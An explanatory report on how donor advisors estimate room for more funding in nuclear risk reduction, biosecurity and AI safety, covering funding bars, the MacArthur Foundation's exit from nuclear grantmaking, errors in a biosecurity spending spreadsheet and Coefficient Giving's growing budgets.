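# How Charity Advisors Estimate Room for More Funding in Nuclear Security, Biosecurity and AI Safety

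## What room for more funding means and who estimates it

Room for more funding is the extra money that an organisation or field could spend in a given period at or above a stated level of cost-effectiveness. Donors care about it because the next gift to a charity may achieve much less than past gifts did. They often rely on specialists to estimate it in three fields that aim to prevent global catastrophes: nuclear risk reduction (lowering the chance that anyone uses nuclear weapons, and limiting the damage if someone does), biosecurity (defence against pandemics, natural or engineered) and AI safety (research and policy meant to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm). Some specialists are donor advisors, which research giving opportunities and recommend them to donors. Others run pooled funds, which combine many donors' gifts and let managers choose the grants. Several do both.

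### Where the term comes from

The term "room for more funding" comes from GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that concentrates on global health and poverty. GiveWell used it to ask what one additional donation to a charity results in. Its standard example was Smile Train, a surgery charity that GiveWell believed had plenty of money but too few skilled surgeons, so more donations would not have paid for more operations. Smile Train had reached its absorptive capacity, the amount of money that existing people and organisations can turn into useful work within a given time.

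A large need does not guarantee room for more funding. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, GiveWell concluded that the relief effort in Japan had no room for more funding, since the Japanese government could pay for the best response possible. A gift there would have had little counterfactual impact, which is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, including what other funders would have done. Earmarking a donation for one programme does not solve this problem, because a charity that can't or won't expand the programme can move its unrestricted money elsewhere and end up doing what it would have done anyway.

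In its first year, GiveWell asked applicants what a significant increase in funding would let them do. GiveWell's *Some simple ways to check "room for more funding"* reports that the answers were not much help, because charities tend to tell funders what they think funders want to hear. From late 2009, GiveWell instead asked how a charity's activities would change at several levels of total unrestricted income, and later checked the answers against what the charity did.

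### The bar and the period

By 2021, GiveWell had come to define its room for more funding as the total of all the opportunities it had found that met a chosen level of cost-effectiveness (GiveWell 2021). That level is the funding bar, the minimum expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. GiveWell states its bar in multiples of cash, so a programme at "8x cash" does eight times as much good as giving the same money directly to the beneficiaries.

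Estimates of room for more funding depend heavily on where the bar is set. Suppose a field has five possible grants, each with its value per dollar measured against a common benchmark.

| Grant | Cost | Value per dollar | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 million | 12 | $2 million |
| B | $3 million | 10 | $5 million |
| C | $5 million | 7 | $10 million |
| D | $10 million | 5 | $20 million |
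| E | $15 million | 2 | $35 million |

A funder with a bar of 10 will report room of $5 million and a funder with a bar of 5 will report $20 million, even though they agree about every grant in the table. If the second funder has only $5 million, it makes grants A and B, and C becomes its marginal grant, the one it would make with its next dollar.

The estimate depends just as much on the period it covers. If grant D pays for a team that needs two years to hire and do its work, the $20 million is a two-year figure, and the room over the first twelve months is nearer $15 million. The estimate also depends on other funders. If a foundation already plans to pay for A, the room for a new donor is $18 million at the low bar, and a gift to A mostly frees the foundation's $2 million for whatever it would have funded next.

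GiveWell's own room for more funding depends on its cost-effectiveness bar, so it can grow without any new need. GiveWell (2022) expected to find up to $750 million of grants in 2022 at 6x cash or better but to raise only $500 million to $600 million, so it planned to raise its bar to 10x. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports a cut from 8x to 6x, which may add around $90 million of grants this year.

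GiveWell sets its threshold at the level where it expects to be able to fund every opportunity it finds above it, so the room for more funding it reports depends partly on its own expected income. If the figure grows from one year to the next, the cause might be better research or the funder having more money, and outsiders cannot tell which without knowing the threshold.

In global health, a reader can look up the bar. Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has halved its bar for global health and wellbeing. At the new level, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), a health grant has to save a year of healthy life for every $100. Nobody can estimate the cost of slightly reducing the chance of nuclear war with that confidence. For goals such as making bioterrorism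 less likely, Coefficient Giving (2025) considers formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less illuminating, and relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and "stack ranking", or putting candidate grants in order. Funders in these fields still have bars, since they turn grants down. But the bar depends on a ranking or a grantmaker's judgement, so two funders who each report $20 million of room may be using quite different standards.

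*Room for more funding*, a short EA Forum reference entry, says that how steeply returns must fall before an organisation has "no room" is a matter of definition. It also notes an argument that a curve of impact against money is a better model than a funding gap. The invented table is a crude version of such a curve, and it contains more information than either single number read from it.

### One organisation's gap

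GiveWell (2019) used a charity's "funding gap" to mean the total the charity believed it could use effectively, minus the income GiveWell projected from the charity's regular donors. Forethought, a non-profit that researches how to navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI, published enough information in late 2025 for readers to estimate a gap of this kind.

Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives two budgets for 2026, a baseline of $4.1 million and an expansion of $5.1 million. Forethought already had enough money to run on the baseline until mid-December 2026. It asked donors for $2.4 million to extend the baseline to June 2027, or $3.9 million to fund the expansion to the same date. The end-of-2026 column below is calculated from those budgets.

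| Plan | 2026 budget | Full-time-equivalent staff | Gap to end of 2026 | Gap to June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $4.1 million | 12.93 | about $0.2 million | $2.4 million |
| Expansion | $5.1 million | 16.02 | about $1.2 million | $3.9 million |

So Forethought's funding gap on a single day could be anywhere from $0.2 million to $3.9 million. Most of that range comes from the choice of end date, and the rest from about three more staff and a larger budget for events and fellowships. Forethought argued that it needed the larger sum because it was in the middle of a hiring round with strong applicants and might have to hire fewer of them than it thought best. That is a fairly concrete claim about absorptive capacity, but whether the extra researchers clear a donor's bar is a separate question that can't be judged from the budget.

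The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs the money of the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $103,000 for Forethought in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The fund also calculated what each applicant would have received from a larger round. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists a further $80,000 for Forethought if the round had $5 million more, and a further $170,000 if it had $15 million more. The larger sum is about 4 percent of the $3.9 million Forethought requested. This small share doesn't show that Forethought needed less than it requested, because the fund was spreading money over dozens of groups and Forethought had other backers. Coefficient Giving and the donor advisor Longview Philanthropy were recommending it to donors in their networks. Those endorsements count in Forethought's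 favour, but they also mean that another donor might well have filled the gap.

### What people mistake for room

People use "funding gap" loosely to mean a fall in spending, a list of unfunded proposals, a neglected topic, or a set of good marginal grants that no one has made. Only the last is room for more funding in the strict sense.

When a large funder leaves a field, as the MacArthur Foundation left nuclear work, the fall in spending measures what grantees lost. How much of that loss is room for more funding depends on how much of the lost work met the bar for funding and which other funders replaced the money. GiveWell makes this distinction for the recent cuts in foreign aid by tracking where aid has stopped and, separately, where the cuts leave cost-effective gaps. About $50 million of the more than $400 million it had committed by mid-2026 went directly to urgent needs that the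 cuts created.

Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers received nearly 500 proposals in its first round and awarded $5.4 million, out of more than $68 million in promising proposals. The remaining $63 million or so is evidence of demand, but the label "promising" is not enough to count it as room for more funding. That would require judging the proposals against a funding standard and asking whether the applicants could hire enough people to carry them all out.

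Neglectedness means how few resources go to a problem or an approach relative to its importance. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* puts philanthropic funding for backchannel diplomacy involving the United States (unofficial talks between people close to rival governments) at $1 million to $4 million a year. Such a small amount is a good reason to look for projects to fund, since the best ones may still need money. But it could equally be small because few people can run such talks, in which case a donor faces the Smile Train problem again. Coefficient Giving treats neglectedness as one of three criteria, along with importance and tractability (how far philanthropic money can contribute to progress).

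The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of further opportunities comes closest to the strict sense of room for more funding, because it specifies the grants, their amounts and the extra budget at which each would be made. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, would have received $780,000 from the first additional $5 million. However, the list rests on the opinions of twelve evaluators in one year.

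### Who makes the estimates

Founders Pledge is a charity whose members, mostly company founders, pledge part of their personal proceeds to good causes. It advises these members and runs the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, a pooled fund it opened in 2022. Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (2022) said the fund would fill small gaps that traditional philanthropy misses, pool gifts for projects that one donor could not fund alone, and publish short summaries of its grants and the reasons for them. Founders Pledge makes most of its argument in the long research reports it publishes on each of the three fields.

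Longview Philanthropy advises major donors free of charge and directed over $50 million in 2025. Anyone can give to its Emerging Challenges Fund, which took in $1.5 million that year from 2,171 donors and has a public annual report. Longview also runs private funds for frontier AI, digital sentience and nuclear weapons policy. It reports on these directly to their donors, which it says leaves room for confidential or higher-variance projects. The public report therefore covers only about 3 percent of the money Longview directed.

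The Long-Term Future Fund gave small donors' money to small projects. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of pooled funds within the Centre for Effective Altruism, and from 2017 it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. It closed in August 2026. Its managers wanted to do other work, and the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* adds that many other grantmakers had entered AI safety by then. About a quarter of the remaining balance went to seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and supports nuclear and biosecurity work only where it overlaps with AI. EA Funds promises quarterly reports and will keep publishing a grants database. It believes the field could use several times the seed grant of about $1 million, but it doesn't specify a funding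 bar or a period for that estimate.

Jaan Tallinn's money reaches grantees through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, an algorithm that turns evaluators' rankings into grant amounts. The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, nearly $10 million of it in matching pledges that grantees collect only if other donors give too. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns about $29 million of the total to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity. The fund publishes the amount for every listed grantee and the names of evaluators who agree to be named. It expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round.

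Coefficient Giving is far larger than the rest. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and most of its money still comes from Good Ventures. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put the total for 2025 at over $1 billion across all causes, including more than $200 million from other donors. Its former programme areas are now funds that outside donors can join. It publishes fund pages and essays on how it sets its priorities and, for global health, its funding bar.

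These organisations are linked by funding and joint work, so their estimates are not independent. Coefficient Giving has helped pay Longview's running costs and works with Founders Pledge on biosecurity. Tallinn and Moskovitz are both funders in the first round of Lightcone Commons, the new platform that will distribute much of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money. When two of these organisations identify the same funding gap, they may have heard about it from the same people.

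Their estimates draw on five kinds of evidence:

- counts of past grants
- reasoning from the structure of a risk
- responses to open calls for proposals
- rankings of the next grant
- forecasts of money to come

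## Counting grants in the nuclear field after the MacArthur Foundation left

Counting past grants is the simplest way to estimate a funding gap. A researcher adds up what foundations give to a field in a normal year, then subtracts what a departing funder used to give. This is easier in nuclear risk reduction than in biosecurity or AI safety, because nuclear funders share a database of their grants. Researchers also had a clear reason to make this estimate for the nuclear field when the MacArthur Foundation, a large American foundation that had supported nuclear work for four decades, announced in 2021 that it would stop.

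The MacArthur Foundation's last nuclear programme was one of its "Big Bets", large programmes with a fixed end. The foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* gives December 2023 as the end date and reports that a strategy review had concluded the programme would not meet its goals in time. The foundation committed a final "capstone" of $30 million for 2021 to 2023. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* puts the whole programme at $130.2 million to 94 organisations. Carnegie Corporation of New York, the other big funder in the field, has given only a little more over four decades, with just over $160 million in nuclear grants since 1983, according to its *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025).

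### What the database records

The Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of more than 50 grantmakers, produces an annual index of peace and security funding and an online map of individual grants. It does so with Candid, an American non-profit that collects data on foundations' grants. The index and map include grants from private foundations, public charities and community foundations, sorted into 24 issue areas, including "nuclear issues".

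Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019) covers grants made in 2017. That year, 330 foundations made 2,162 peace and security grants worth $435.4 million. Of these, 203 grants worth $48.1 million were for nuclear issues.

These totals leave out gifts that individuals make directly to a charity. The most recent year may also be incomplete, because foundations send in their own records and Candid's deadline for 2019 grants was the end of June 2020. A grant can count under more than one heading, so the index's three main headings add up to $548.5 million, which is $113 million more than the foundations gave. The totals also depend on what counts as "nuclear". The index has a separate category for "weapons", with another $44.9 million in it.

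The database supplies two of the three numbers needed to estimate a shortfall, the field's yearly total and the departing funder's yearly average. The researcher has to rely on a forecast for the third, which is how much new funders will add.

### Toma's estimate

Alexandra Toma, then the executive director of the Peace and Security Funders Group, made the best-known estimate in June 2022. The Patient Philanthropy Fund paid her group $2,000 for it. That fund invests donors' money to spend on extraordinary opportunities years or even centuries from now, and a major funder's exit from an important field could be one such opportunity. Its managers asked Founders Pledge, which advises the fund, whether MacArthur's exit had created anything worth funding.

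According to Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*, giving $2,000 to a group working on nuclear risk would have been mostly symbolic. Founders Pledge commissioned an analysis instead, which looked more useful because other funders were deciding whether to step in. Its own rough calculation had put the funding shortfall at more than $7 million. If the analysis found that no important work was in danger, donors could spend that money on something else.

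Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put private philanthropy for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year. MacArthur had given an average of about $15 million of that each year between 2014 and 2020, so its exit would leave $32 million. But Longview Philanthropy had just started a nuclear programme, which Toma expected to give around $10 million a year. That would bring the total to $42 million a year, about $5 million below the original total. The shortfall would begin only after 2023, because MacArthur was still paying out about $10 million a year in final "capstone" grants.

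The table shows the same calculation for each period, in millions of dollars a year. The totals in the second and fourth rows are calculated from Toma's inputs.

| Period | MacArthur | Longview | Other funders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exit | 15 | 0 | 32 | 47 |
| Capstone years, with Longview | 10 | 10 | 32 | 52 |
| After 2023, with Longview | 0 | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| After 2023, without Longview | 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

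The "other funders" column stays constant, which is an assumption. Toma listed among her uncertainties that other major funders might leave, new ones might arrive, and the smaller ones might change strategy.

Her MacArthur figure is also less certain than it looks. *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), an evaluation of the programme by the consultancy ORS Impact for MacArthur, counts 228 grants to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020. They were worth $100.8 million, or about $17.5 million a year. Subtracting Longview's $10 million leaves a shortfall of $7.5 million, which is close to Founders Pledge's earlier figure and 50% higher than Toma's. A $2.5 million difference in one average changes the shortfall this much because the shortfall is small compared with the figures used to calculate it.

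Toma wrote in a personal capacity, but she ran an association of funders in this field, and in the report she invites new funders to join it. She therefore knew unusually well who funded what, but she was hardly a disinterested judge of whether the field deserved more money.

### The missing $10 million

The forecast for Longview proved wrong within six months. Longview had started its nuclear programme in December 2021 because MacArthur was leaving, and it recruited Carl Robichaud, who had run Carnegie's nuclear grantmaking. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*, the post that introduced the programme in early 2022, said its leaders would make grants "potentially totalling up to $10 million initially". It added that the budget was not fixed and could grow if they found good enough opportunities.

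Toma treated this as $10 million a year, but the post doesn't say it was annual. If Longview had taken two years to spend the money, her other figures would give a shortfall of $10 million a year rather than $5 million.

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, so did the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of its foundation. The Future Fund had been expected to provide roughly $10 million a year for nuclear work. In December Longview updated its post to say that the size of the programme was now "to be determined" while it looked for new funders. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a 2023 guide for donors, reports that one of the Future Fund's largest grants had been partly for nuclear grantmaking. Some grants that FTX-linked bodies had promised reportedly never arrived, and grantees faced the risk that a bankruptcy court would order them to return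 money.

Founders Pledge then restated the gap without Longview's $10 million. This tripled the estimated shortfall, from $5 million to $15 million a year, although the record of past grants had not changed. A cut of $15 million from $47 million is 32 percent and leaves $32 million, which the guide rounds to "about $30 million".

Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote that Longview's nuclear programme had only about $500,000 to allocate in 2023, and less than $1 million on hand when he was writing. The programme had two specialist grantmakers, Robichaud and Matthew Gentzel.

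Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, did not replace the Future Fund. Its *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking* records an April 2022 grant of $500,000 over two years for Robichaud's work, which seems to have been nearly all it gave to the field that year. havlickova.blanka (2021), in *What will be the total size of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants*, had asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict its 2022 nuclear total. They expected $1.83 million, and the answer was $505,250. Todd attributed Open Philanthropy's limited giving to a higher funding bar and a decision to concentrate on AI safety and biosecurity.

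Todd thought that Robichaud and Gentzel could use $3 million a year or more, and that a group of smaller donors might specialise in providing it. They could choose the best of the work that MacArthur had stopped funding and look for work that nobody had funded before. He pointed out that philanthropists were giving hundreds of millions of dollars to work on AI safety, on catastrophic biological risks and on factory farming, while their yearly spending on preventing nuclear war was less than a third of what the film *Oppenheimer* cost.

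This kind of estimate is more useful than the $15 million because it concerns what two particular people could do with more money. It is also much smaller. But Todd had not looked at specific grants. He said it was unclear how far policy work could succeed, and he was not sure that nuclear security was a better use of money than AI safety or biosecurity. He expected the gap to appeal most to donors who doubt the case for AI safety but still think the world underrates catastrophic risks. His $3 million is therefore a guess about how much more money the two people could use, and it does not measure what the grants would achieve per dollar.

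### Why other counts differ

Toma's figures put MacArthur's share of the field's funding at about a third. Longview's launch post gives two much larger shares, one from the Peace and Security Funding Index for 2018 and another that it credits to ORS Impact. MacArthur's dollar amounts in the first two rows below, and everything in the last column, are calculated from the published shares and totals.

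| Count | Field total | MacArthur's share | MacArthur's grants | Left without MacArthur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding Index, 2018 | $51.9 million | 54% | $28.0 million | $23.9 million |
| ORS Impact, as Longview cites it | $81 million | 45% | $36.5 million | $44.5 million |
| Toma | $47 million | 32% | $15 million | $32 million |

Part of the difference comes from comparing single years with averages. Foundations often make large grants that cover several years. If a database records the whole grant in the year it was awarded, a foundation's giving will vary from year to year even when its grantees spend at a steady rate. MacArthur's $28 million in 2018 was nearly twice its average for 2014 to 2020. A donor who treated 2018 as a typical year would think the field was losing more than half its money.

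The totals also depend on which version of the database a researcher uses. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, lists yearly totals and cites the online funding map as the source for settling it.

| Year | Nuclear funding on Manifold's list | Funding Index |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million | |
| 2017 | $72.9 million | $48.1 million |
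| 2018 | $83.7 million | $51.9 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million | |
| 2020 | $33.5 million | |
| 2021 | $27.2 million | |

The two differ by about $25 million for 2017 and $32 million for 2018, although the same two organisations maintain both. Late reporting by foundations could explain some of the gap. Scope could explain more, since Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group say the map also covers the US government. ORS Impact's $81 million is close to the $83.7 million on Manifold's list, so it may well come from the map or a similar source.

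Shares of the total are even less stable. Nuclear issues made up 11 percent of the index's peace and security funding in 2017. In autumn 2022, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger* used the map to put the 2021 share below 1 percent. Nuclear grants fell over those years, but by less than nine tenths, so most of the drop in share must come from a larger total.

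In the yearly series, the field's funding had fallen to $27.2 million by 2021. That is less than Founders Pledge expected it to be after MacArthur left, even though MacArthur was still making capstone grants at the time. Other funders may already have cut back, but it's at least as likely that many of the 2021 grants had not yet been added to the database.

### Whether the lost grants were worth replacing

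Even if the field did lose $15 million a year, only the part that paid for good work counts as room for more funding. MacArthur paid for an evaluation of its own programme, which provides some direct evidence of how good the work was.

The programme aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons and to eliminate existing stockpiles. MacArthur hoped for a stable system of treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the materials by 2030. ORS Impact found that, in the short term, grantees had produced credible policy ideas, kept unofficial talks between rival governments going, and contributed to some national decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina. But it saw no "clear line of sight" from this work to the 2025 goal, let alone the 2030 one. It blamed much of this on the political climate, including American withdrawal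 from several agreements. It also found the grants spread over so many topics that in some areas it could not tell how they were supposed to work together.

ORS Impact measured the grants against a very ambitious goal, so its evaluation alone is not enough reason for donors not to replace the lost funding. It described most of the gains from dialogue as "palliative", meaning that they slowed a decline without reversing it. A donor who mainly wants to avoid a war between the United States and Russia might still pay for that. But the evaluation rules out treating the whole $15 million as work of proven value. Other donors also seem to have had doubts. *Reclaiming Relevance*, by Open Nuclear Network, a group that works on nuclear risk, argues that more investment is unlikely unless donors change their expectations about impact or someone addresses their concerns.

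Toma did not want donors to replace MacArthur's grants one for one either. She complained that some funders keep a grantee on "philanthropic life-support" by being its only backer and giving it enough to survive but too little to do its job well. The reasons she gave included ego, inertia and loyalty to particular experts. She thought some organisations should use the moment to merge or close, and noted that she had closed one herself.

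She advised a new funder to start with the organisations that had depended most on MacArthur, find out which were in danger, and then ask whether any of those did highly effective work. For organisations that would survive on other money, the funder should ask whether they were about to cut an especially promising programme. The resulting list of good grants might total $2 million or $20 million. A database can help show how much each organisation depended on MacArthur, because it lists the other funders, but it has no information about effectiveness.

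Toma wanted donors to pay for much that MacArthur had never funded, including lobbying, donations to political action committees, mass campaigns and professional public relations. In 15 years in the field, she could recall only one occasion when anyone had hired a public relations firm to help nuclear experts with their message. If she is right, the field had room for more funding before MacArthur left, and that room could be larger than $15 million. She wrote that the exact size of the gap mattered less than the neglect of the whole field. But she left open how well existing organisations could absorb a large influx of money.

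The better argument for acting quickly is the risk of losing experts. Toma had "very high confidence" that MacArthur's exit would cause a brain drain that might be irreversible. Experts who lose their jobs take up other careers, and a donor who arrives five years later may find nobody to hire, so a temporary fall in funding would permanently reduce the field's absorptive capacity. The little evidence about what followed is less alarming. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* explains that one part of the capstone gave flexible support to the field's anchor organisations, and the foundation reports that many core organisations made progress on their funding and financial stability. This is only weak evidence that other donors replaced the money, because an organisation can also steady its finances by cutting staff.

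Founders Pledge drew a different lesson from the shortfall, which was that grantees who need new money are more open to new priorities. A donor who arrives during a crisis can therefore influence a field far more than the size of the gift would suggest. Founders Pledge's main priority was work on limiting a nuclear war after the first weapon goes off. This bargaining power lasts only while grantees are short of money, so each donor has less influence as the argument persuades more of them to give.

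How much MacArthur's exit matters depends partly on whether governments fund the same work. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* puts the US federal budget for arms control, safeguards and threat reduction at about $2.3 billion a year. MacArthur's $15 million is less than 1 percent of that, so if private and public money paid for the same work, losing it would barely change the value of the next dollar. But governments rarely pay people to criticise their own nuclear policy, and they can't run unofficial talks. For work like that, the $47 million is the right comparison. The federal budget is more relevant to technical research on securing nuclear material, which governments do fund.

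### The field in 2026

The newest count, from the same Longview page, which dates from after May 2026, is about $45 million a year in philanthropic funding for nuclear risk reduction worldwide. That is about $2 million below Toma's starting point and about $15 million above the $30 million that Founders Pledge expected to remain.

Forecasters had expected much less funding. Founders Pledge came to think it should have paid for a more quantitative study, and posted some of the open questions on forecasting sites. Metaculus' *How much philanthropic funding will go to nuclear issues in 2025?* (2022) drew a median forecast of $17.6 million, with half of the probability between $7.1 million and $39 million. Longview's figure is above the upper end of that range. The Manifold question, which hardly anyone traded on, pointed to $5.5 million.

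The newest count doesn't show the collapse the forecasters expected, but it would be unfair to score the forecasts on this alone. Only six people answered the Metaculus question. Longview gives a rounded yearly figure, which may cover different funders from the database, and Manifold's question depends on the funding map, where two counts of the same year can differ by $30 million. The forecasters may also have assumed that funding would keep falling because the series dropped from $83.7 million to $27.2 million in three years, but the last figure was probably incomplete.

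Some new money arrived through the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which Carnegie announced in April 2025. The consortium began with up to $10.2 million over two years, about the size of Toma's original shortfall, but much of it came from funders already active in the field.

Longview nevertheless maintains that nobody fully replaced MacArthur's money. Whether that is right depends on the starting point. Ignoring inflation, funding has almost recovered to Toma's figure of $47 million, but it is still nearly half below ORS Impact's figure of $81 million. Longview adds that less than half of the $45 million, or under $22.5 million a year, goes to the work it considers most relevant to catastrophic risk, above all preventing a nuclear war that involves the United States, Russia or China. Its case for more money rests mainly on that judgement about which grants matter, and a reader who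 disagrees will find a much smaller gap in the same data.

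## Counting grants in biosecurity and AI safety

Grants are harder to count in biosecurity and AI safety than in nuclear risk reduction, a small field with about $45 million a year in philanthropy and a shared database of grants. Researchers don't agree on what counts as biosecurity, so one can report a total nearly 30 times larger than another's. A single funder supplies more than half of AI safety spending, which is growing so fast that a careful count goes out of date within months.

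### Where biosecurity begins and ends

People use "biosecurity" for at least three overlapping fields. The broadest, global health security, covers any infectious disease that can spread across borders, including antibiotic-resistant infections. Pandemic preparedness covers vaccines, treatments, disease surveillance and plans for a worldwide outbreak. Work on global catastrophic biological risks is much narrower and deals with outbreaks bad enough to do lasting damage to civilisation. Many people in that last field worry mostly about engineered pathogens. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* argues that natural diseases are a smaller part of the risk because evolution favours pathogens that spread and survive, rather than those that kill as many people as possible.

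A spreadsheet from early 2024 shows how much the funding total depends on what counts as biosecurity. A contractor for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) built it in about 40 hours and shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum. The contractor found more than 100 foundations funding work such as rapid vaccines, bioweapons policy and far-UVC light, which kills germs in indoor air, and made a low and a high estimate of what each spent. The low estimates totaled about $780 million a year and the high ones $1.6 billion. The contractor settled on about $1 billion, of which around $700 million came from two very large health funders, the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation.

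To split the total by type of work, the contractor divided each large funder's spending equally among the areas that funder listed as priorities. The first version mistakenly counted a funder's whole budget under every one of its areas. A reader noticed the error, and the table uses the corrected figures. The contractor did not sort the figures into this report's three fields, so they match those fields only approximately.

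| Field | What the total includes | Philanthropy per year |
|---|---|---|
| Global health security | Everything in the spreadsheet | $1,036 million |
| Pandemic preparedness | Everything except antibiotic resistance and basic research on how pathogens cause disease | $725 million |
| Catastrophic biological risk | Only the spreadsheet's category for this risk | $38 million |

The equal split is a crude assumption. For antibiotic resistance, the contractor could compare the result with an outside estimate of $200 million to $230 million a year. Correcting the spreadsheet's arithmetic lowered its figure from about $140 million to $114 million, which is further from the only available check.

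The $38 million has a different weakness in that it counts only funders with ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good). When a reader asked, the contractor agreed, without great confidence, that these funders probably supplied more than 80 percent of philanthropic money for catastrophic biological risk. The $38 million can't support that estimate because it excludes all other funders. The better evidence is that the contractor looked for work on these risks outside the movement and found little. The main exceptions were policy organisations such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

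Spending left out of a low total for catastrophic risk may still help reduce that risk. A vaccine platform developed for a tropical disease might be what the world needs against an engineered virus. But a donor can't count the whole vaccine budget as spending on catastrophic risk, because most of it would go to ordinary diseases even if nobody worried about engineered ones.

### A five-year request counted as one year

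The spreadsheet's estimate for governments contained a larger mistake. The contractor put US government spending on biosecurity at about $88 billion a year, out of roughly $100 billion for all governments, and concluded that the United States supplied about 90 percent of the total. A reader checked the White House source and found that the $88.2 billion was a five-year funding request. That is about $17.6 billion a year, or 18 percent of $100 billion.

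Even the $17.6 billion was only a request, and Congress could approve less. The contractor replaced it with the $24.3 billion that the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, estimated for US spending in 2023. That estimate includes Defense Department spending, which the request left out.

The US share is still uncertain because the $100 billion for all governments is extrapolated from two countries. The contractor found that the United States and Britain spent an average of 1.5 percent of their health budgets on biosecurity, rounded this down to 1 percent, and applied it to the whole world. The US part of that average relied on the $88.2 billion, so the mistake also inflated the world total. Correcting only the US figure therefore makes the US share look too small. The contractor now treats $100 billion as an upper bound and thinks the true total might be half that. The table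 shows the US share for both totals.

| US figure | Share if governments spend $100 billion | Share if they spend $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $88.2 billion (five-year request read as one year) | 88% | Impossible |
| $17.6 billion (the request per year) | 18% | 35% |
| $24.3 billion (estimated spending in 2023) | 24% | 49% |

The United States might therefore supply between a fifth and a half of government spending. The same 1 percent also went into a second estimate of philanthropic spending, which the contractor had used to check the total for the foundations. The two estimates agreed fairly well, but this is less reassuring because the second partly uses that incorrect figure.

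The correction affects what donors should do, because the original figure gave those who trusted it a reason to fund more US policy work. The contractor had written that US policy was the clearest way to shift large amounts of money towards biosecurity, but removed this from the main text after the correction. The reader who found the mistake thought that policy work on catastrophic biological risk already focused too much on the United States and Britain.

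### Coefficient Giving's place in biosecurity

Coefficient Giving has expanded in both fields since the spreadsheet appeared. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published on 9 September, gives these totals:

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by early September |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected for the year |

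Biosecurity funding grew faster than Coefficient Giving had forecast. Earlier in the year, its *Request for Proposals Biosecurity* (2026) gave an expected total of more than $100 million for 2026.

How important this growth looks depends on where the field's boundary is drawn. Coefficient Giving committed at least $120 million more in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2024. That increase would raise the spreadsheet's broadest total by about 12 percent, but it would more than quadruple the total for catastrophic biological risk.

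How much the field appears to depend on one funder also varies with how the field is defined. In the spreadsheet, Open Philanthropy ranked between fourth and eighth among biosecurity funders, with about 3 percent of the money. But it gave $30 million of the roughly $43 million a year from the four main funders of work on catastrophic risk. The others were Effective Giving, a European donor advisor, at $10 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $1.7 million, and Founders Pledge at $1 million.

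Philanthropic funding for work on catastrophic biological risk was at least $67.5 million in 2025, with $65 million from Coefficient Giving and $2.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The minimum for 2026 is already above $150 million. Coefficient Giving provided 96 percent of the 2025 figure, but its share of all funding was lower because the figure leaves out smaller funders. Its share could fall further if the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, makes substantial grants under its new programme on resistance to biological threats.

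One reader of the spreadsheet doubted that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) needed a total. Open Philanthropy had granted $191 million to biosecurity by February 2024, and the reader thought it should study the cost-effectiveness of its marginal grants instead. That seems right for a funder that already knows the field. The total is more useful to a new donor, mainly because it shows how likely Coefficient Giving is to have already looked at a project.

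### What the AI safety series leaves out

Coefficient Giving's AI series covers technical research, security and field-building (training people and setting up organisations). Its label doesn't include AI governance, the study of laws and institutions for AI. Coefficient Giving invited separate applications for governance work in its *Request for Proposals*, with a deadline in January 2026. The series excludes safety spending by governments, other donors and AI companies.

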